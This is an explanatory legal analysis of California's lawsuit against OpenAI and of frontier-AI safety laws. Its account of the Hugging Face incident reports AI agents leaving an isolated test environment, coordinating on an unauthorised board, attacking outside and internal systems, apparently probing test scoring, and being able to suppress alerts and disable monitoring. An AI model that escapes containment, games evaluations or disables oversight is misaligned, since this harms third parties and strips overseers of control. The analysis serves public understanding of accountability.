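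California's consumer law reaches well beyond advertisements. In the 1990s, Nike publicly denied that its suppliers mistreated workers, and an activist sued, claiming the denials were false. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that consumer law can cover a company's factual statements about its own operations if they are aimed at likely customers, even in a press release. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nike had told the truth. A blog post about how carefully OpenAI tests its models is a similar statement, although OpenAI could argue that it was writing for researchers and officials.

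### What a state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable members of the public about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money. Private citizens can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so most false safety claims are left to public officials to challenge.

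A company can commit an **unfair practice** without making a false statement. California's courts have used several tests for unfairness. Under one, a judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. In the invented example, skipping three months of testing saved the company $6 billion and added $10 billion to the expected harm. A judge who accepted both figures could find the early release unfair, regardless of what the company had promised. Under another test, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also uses, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

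The ban on unlawful practices lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law, such as one against entering computer systems without permission, as unfair competition.

A **public nuisance** is conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with something the public has a right to, such as health or safety, and that affects a considerable number of people. The victims don't have to be the defendant's customers. The state must show that the defendant helped cause the harm and that the harm outweighs the social value of its conduct.

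Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to modern businesses. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case differs from both because the harm came from the company's own experiments, not from anything it had sold.

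### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and code. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, should have stayed inside an isolated research environment.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, although they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

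OpenAI had already missed several warnings, including the crash of an internal server a week earlier. It says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It later called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was entirely foreseeable, which could be true even if it surprised OpenAI.

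### What California alleges

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The allegations are still untested. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

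#### The safety statements

The deception claim in the California Attorney General's complaint concerns what OpenAI said about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were insufficient, broke its internal policies and kept testing anyway.

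OpenAI has already conceded part of this. After the attack, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission is strong evidence because it concerns the same subject as the promises. A court would still have to compare the exact wording of each promise with what OpenAI was doing at the time, because a company whose monitoring has gaps can truthfully say "we monitor our models" but not "we monitor every test".

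The state must also show that the statements mattered to the people who read them. This may be hard, because no customer had bought the experimental models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as releasing an experimental model in July, but the attack happened during testing. The California Attorney General accepts that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but alleges that it omits or removes them for experiments. A ChatGPT user may therefore have received the product OpenAI described.

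The state can reply that customers trust OpenAI with their data and want to know whether it can control its own systems. A bank deciding whether to give OpenAI its records would want to know if, as the complaint alleges, experimental agents also attacked OpenAI's internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

#### Growth before safety

The California Attorney General blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This accuses OpenAI of diluting its mission, although the case doesn't depend on how the company's founding documents define that mission.

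California can prove deception without proving why OpenAI took the risk. Motive matters more to the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a judge weighs the danger against what the company was trying to achieve. The missed warnings are not enough to prove that OpenAI put speed or money ahead of safety, because a company that cared only about safety could also miss them through incompetence. Better evidence would be a record of someone at OpenAI rejecting a safer test because it would take longer or cost more.

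#### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Less careful descriptions make the number easy to misread. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint then described it as one of at least 80 reported cyber incidents. A loss of control could mean one agent opening a forbidden web page or 700 agents attacking a company. The total is also little help in estimating how often control fails unless OpenAI discloses how many tests it ran.

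OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state disagrees and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The break-in would make the later attack much harder to call unexpected if OpenAI knew about it at the time, or support the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was poor if the company found out only afterwards.

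#### The alleged obstruction

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for records, around the end of that month. He says OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

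OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times. It evidently didn't withhold everything, since the figure of more than 80 came from the company. But investigators can't tell from a total what went wrong or whether OpenAI has fixed it. The alleged obstruction helps to explain why the state sued instead of waiting for more documents, but it isn't one of the two claims in the lawsuit, so proving it would not win the case.

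### The objection that other laboratories have the same problem

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

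He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But this is a weak defence to the deception claim, because competitors having the same problem doesn't make a misleading statement accurate. It may even help the state show that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, since every major laboratory has identified it.

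The objection is stronger on nuisance and the choice of remedy. If no developer can reliably contain its most capable models, OpenAI may have been as careful as anyone could be while still doing the research. An order against OpenAI alone would also slow it down while its rivals went on testing. Anthropic cited this problem as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

Bonta could reduce the unfairness by applying the same tests to Anthropic. He said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Reuters reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 80, because Anthropic was counting break-ins and OpenAI was counting every loss of control it reported. A fair comparison would require the same kind of count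 from both companies, and what each had told the public about its testing. If these were similar, the state would need a good reason for suing only OpenAI.

### What the state wants from the court

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

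IBTimes UK reported that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as a violation:

| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty for the two defendants together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each customer who saw a misleading statement, if there were a million | 1 million | $5 billion |

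A $400,000 penalty would make no difference to OpenAI. The court order could matter more, since it might require OpenAI to stop or slow some of its research. According to NPR, Bonta told reporters that the law simply forbids companies to build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards", but a judge would have to decide which safeguards are proper. An order to shut down any test in which an agent leaves its environment would be much easier to enforce than an order to "test safely", which would be nearly impossible to enforce.

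Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This could reveal whether anyone at OpenAI compared the cost of safer testing with the cost of delay. But Myrow cautioned that the public may see little of this if the parties settle before trial.

California also has a financial reason not to push AI companies too hard. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but officials who decide whether to accept a settlement may feel some of the same pressure as the directors they supervise.

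### Why the charity is a defendant

California Attorney General Bonta treats the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as a single defendant, "OpenAI", and sues both under the same two laws, neither of which is a charity law. His announcement concerns OpenAI's testing and what it told the public, and does not mention the memorandum of understanding. The state could in principle argue that a breach of charity law was also an unlawful business practice, but the lawsuit as he described it doesn't depend on that argument.

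Including the Foundation makes sense because it chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee has authority over how the company develops models. It is also the original OpenAI nonprofit, so it may be responsible for older safety statements. But including it may simply be routine. In June the Florida Attorney General also named the Foundation in a lawsuit about ChatGPT. The defendants included Altman and five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

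Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an awkward position because any penalty it paid would come out of the assets he is supposed to protect. In December 2024 his office reminded OpenAI that those assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The state should also want the Foundation to do its job of questioning OpenAI Group, but the lawsuit gives the Foundation a reason to defend the company's safety practices, because admitting that they were inadequate could make the Foundation liable too.

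#### What charity law could add

San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* describes powers over charities that would let Bonta investigate whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the warnings before the attack. He could also use them to ask a judge to enforce the memorandum or remove directors who had neglected their duties.

A consumer case is badly suited to changing who governs OpenAI. A judge could order better monitoring and still leave the same people on both boards. In May 2026, two months before the attack, the Economic Security Project published a coalition's call for Bonta to examine whether the Foundation was following the memorandum and whether it could oversee the company independently. California's lawsuit doesn't address either question.

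Consumer law lets the state act directly against OpenAI Group, which is not a party to the memorandum, and it provides for penalties, unlike the memorandum. It would also work against Anthropic, Google or Meta, none of which has a charity for the attorney general to supervise. Bonta could bring a consumer case first, and the documents he obtains might show him whether a charity case is also worth bringing.

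### The other investigations

By early November, Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena on OpenAI, a year after agreeing not to oppose the company's recapitalisation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The subpoena compels OpenAI to provide information, and a court can enforce it, but it doesn't imply that the company broke the law. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could use the records to enforce consumer law and to check whether OpenAI has met the conditions she set in 2025.

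*OpenAI Report Card* reported that the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The demands are part of an inquiry into the whole industry, and the FTC can compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and testify. Myrow says that the FTC opened the inquiry after the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reported that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

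The FTC has more limited power to punish than California does. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, only for breaking an order it has already imposed. Federal law also largely exempts genuine charities from the FTC's authority, so the agency could act against OpenAI Group or Anthropic but perhaps not against the OpenAI Foundation.

The investigation by 42 states began in June, before the attack, and mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) describes New York's subpoena, which requests records on user engagement, health data, elderly users and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. These records could show that OpenAI kept a harmful feature because it made people use ChatGPT more, which would be evidence of mission dilution in a different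 part of the business.

| Action | Main subject | What officials can compel | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | Hugging Face and other losses of control | Documents and sworn testimony; changes and penalties if the state wins | The state must prove its case |
| Delaware's subpoena, autumn 2026 | OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Information | Any penalty would need a separate case |
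| FTC demands, October 2026 | Safety incidents and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents, written answers and testimony | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| Inquiry by 42 states, June 2026 | Advertising, personal data and vulnerable users | Documents, through New York's subpoena | Each state must sue under its own law |

Other states have gone further than asking for records. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT to children and adults, according to the Associated Press. Florida has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it has outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Fifteen states besides California have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which keeps the evidence available even if they never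 sue.

Days before California filed its case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian account of a MediaPost report. If the nonprofits rely on the same laws as Bonta, they will have a harder time, because they would have to show that the companies had caused them to lose money or property, or had harmed them in a way that the general public did not share.

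### Whether such lawsuits teach companies to promise less

If states punish companies for breaking safety promises, companies may respond by promising less, since they can't deceive the public about a safety measure they never mention. The public would then have fewer commitments to hold them to.

Suppose an AI company can win business worth $200 million by promising to monitor every test, and the monitoring costs $150 million. If nobody punishes false promises, the company makes the most money by promising and not monitoring. If it expects to pay $250 million for breaking the promise, it does best to keep the promise and make $50 million. If the monitoring cost $220 million instead, it would do best to promise nothing, so the penalty would deter only a promise that the company wouldn't have kept.

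The objection is stronger for promises that a careful company might break by accident. If the company paid $150 million for monitoring and still had a 30% chance of missing a test, its expected penalty of $75 million would exceed its $50 million gain. It would stay silent, even though its monitoring would usually have worked. California's rule on deception could have this effect because the state doesn't have to prove intent. But judges must consider whether a violation was wilful when they set the penalty, so they can treat an honest failure more leniently.

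Companies may also keep making promises but word them more vaguely. Courts generally ignore boasts such as "safety is at the heart of what we do", because no reasonable customer treats them as statements of fact. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer such a boast to a specific claim like "we monitor every test". Customers who need a precise assurance, such as banks, could still insist on one in a contract, but members of the public have no contract to negotiate.

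The lawsuit may do the most harm by discouraging voluntary disclosure. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press reported that the complaint cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. The lawsuit might lead OpenAI's competitors to publish less, or to investigate less thoroughly so that they have less to publish.

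Silence wouldn't fully protect companies, because claims of unfairness and public nuisance don't depend on what a company has said, and officials can demand its records. A state could also make disclosure safer by seeking lower penalties for incidents a company reported promptly and higher ones for those it hid. But an attorney general can demand records only after learning there is something to investigate, and in July the warning came from Hugging Face. A legal duty to report serious incidents would address this more directly, because a company that said nothing would be breaking the law.

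## Safety laws that apply whatever a company's form

A restaurant and a charity's soup kitchen have to follow the same hygiene rules, although one has owners and the other doesn't. Lawmakers can likewise regulate how AI companies develop and release models, instead of who controls the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would then have the same duties, and none of them could escape these by changing its legal form.

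California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for the most advanced models, and these share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer writes its own safety rules, publishes them and must then follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California left so much to the companies because they have much of the expertise and because AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be useless, while waiting could leave the public unprotected. California's law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives companies' incident reports, so both are well informed but have a stake in the subject.

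### How California's law works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties and all the state's fines apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). That figure includes revenue from companies under the same control, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its parent company's revenue.

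A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

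In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles models that only its own staff use. But SB 53 sets no danger threshold or minimum testing period. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

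Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the invented example, releasing a model three months early saved the company $6 billion, or 6,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

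Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so it would have to qualify in another way, for example if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General brought the lawsuit over the attack under the state's older unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

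#### Whistle-blowers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 therefore protects some of the employees who might provide those tips. A developer may not forbid them by contract to report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting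 channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised such late changes. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees keep their rights under California's general whistle-blower law, including the right to report breaches of SB 53. But a salesperson who reports a danger that breaks no law may have much less protection than a safety engineer who does the same.

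### How a company can rewrite its framework

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year but lets it change the framework at any time without an official's approval. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a "material modification".

The company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the framework. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, would satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was therefore part of the voluntary policy. The attorney general could still seek a penalty for a false statement about that policy, because the law's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says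 about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The duty to justify changes should still make it easier to detect when a company dilutes its mission. OpenAI gave no reason on its tax form for removing the word "safely" from its mission, but a large developer that weakens its SB 53 framework must publish its reason. Investigators can later compare that reason with what staff wrote to each other at the time.

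### What Illinois, New York and the European Union add

**Illinois**'s governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with their frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

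The auditors' full reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Lawyers disagree about when other parts of the law take effect, with National Law Review listing most duties under 2028 and Wilson Sonsini (2026) putting most provisions in 2027.

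California nearly required audits too. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

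Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. An auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own rules, which addresses the complaint that nobody checks. But a developer that cut its promised testing from eight weeks to three the next year would still pass if it did the three weeks.

**New York**'s Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law.

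Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking power broad. If it is broad enough, officials could close a gap in the law without waiting for the legislature, for instance by defining a material change to a framework. The fines are small here too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), a less reliable source, gives $3 million for repeat violations. The wiki puts the original figures at $10 million and $30 million.

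The **European Union** goes furthest, because its AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as follow their own policies. The developer of a model that poses a "systemic risk" must test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly small differences of definition and scope like this one have often obstructed legislation.

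The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

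### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is also to check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the results and make sure problems get fixed.

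The committee resembles OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the accord extends this safeguard to companies such as Meta that have no safety mission in their legal form. But the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose undemanding ones. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but no official can fine a company for ignoring it. A company could make its promise to use an outside auditor enforceable by writing it into its SB 53 framework, because California could then penalise the company for breaking it.

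### If a company weakens its policy before a release

Suppose it is March 2028 and all these laws are in force. A company has promised in its framework to test each model for eight weeks before release. After three weeks of testing it has found nothing, and waiting another five would cost it $2 billion in sales. On 1 March the company changes "eight weeks" to "three weeks", and on 8 March it releases the model.

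If the company had released the model without changing its framework, it would have broken SB 53. Because it changed the framework first, it has until 31 March to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Customers could be using the model for 23 days before outsiders learn about the change, unless the risk summary due on release day reveals it. SB 53 doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime, so California's attorney general could argue that the company was still bound by the version on its website.

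The company might also give false reasons. If it wrote that the last five weeks of testing had never found anything, and an employee produced an email showing that testing in those weeks had once found a serious danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty for a misleading statement. If the company instead admitted that it could no longer accept the delay, its statement would be true and the weaker framework would probably be lawful.

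| Regime | What an official could do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework or lying about the change | The company may rewrite the framework if it gives honest reasons |
| Illinois | Read the auditor's full report and seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | The audit is yearly and uses the company's own rules |
| New York | Seek a penalty for breaking the framework, and write stricter rules | New rules would come too late for this release |
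| European Union | Test the model, restrict or withdraw it in Europe, and fine the company up to 3% of turnover | An investigation takes time, and the model could stay on sale elsewhere |
| White House accord | Ask the company for an explanation | The company doesn't have to give one |

The European Commission might also hear about the change sooner. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission any update to their framework within five business days, which in this case would be by the day of the release. The Commission would have to show that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk, which is harder to establish than how many weeks the company spent on testing. It wouldn't have to prove that the company broke a promise.

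### Whether conduct rules can replace structural safeguards

Conduct rules apply to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have no charity or trust to restrain them. The rules can also keep careful developers from losing customers to faster rivals, for example by requiring both to test for eight weeks.

The American state laws achieve this only partly, because each company sets its own standard. California can fine a developer that promises eight weeks of testing and does seven, but not a rival that promises three and does three. Like lawsuits over misleading safety claims, such a law can encourage companies to promise less. A common minimum would solve that problem, but officials would have to set it, and even the developers struggle to measure how dangerous their models are.

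Directors can act on dangers that no law mentions. A model that contributed to 30 deaths, or slightly harmed a million people in separate incidents, would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still halt its release, but SB 53 gives no official that power. The committee can also see results before a release, whereas officials often learn about a problem only when the company or an employee tells them. The committee loses this advantage if managers keep bad news from it.

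Structural safeguards are also less exposed to national politics. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. He can't repeal state laws, but Congress could replace all three state laws with a weaker federal one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The rights of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust to appoint directors would survive such a change.

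The two approaches can reinforce each other. SB 53's quarterly reports let directors learn of bad news without relying on the chief executive's goodwill. The law also requires each framework to describe the internal governance that will implement it. If OpenAI wrote the committee's power to stop a release into the framework it publishes under SB 53, a manager who ignored the committee would put the company in breach of state law.
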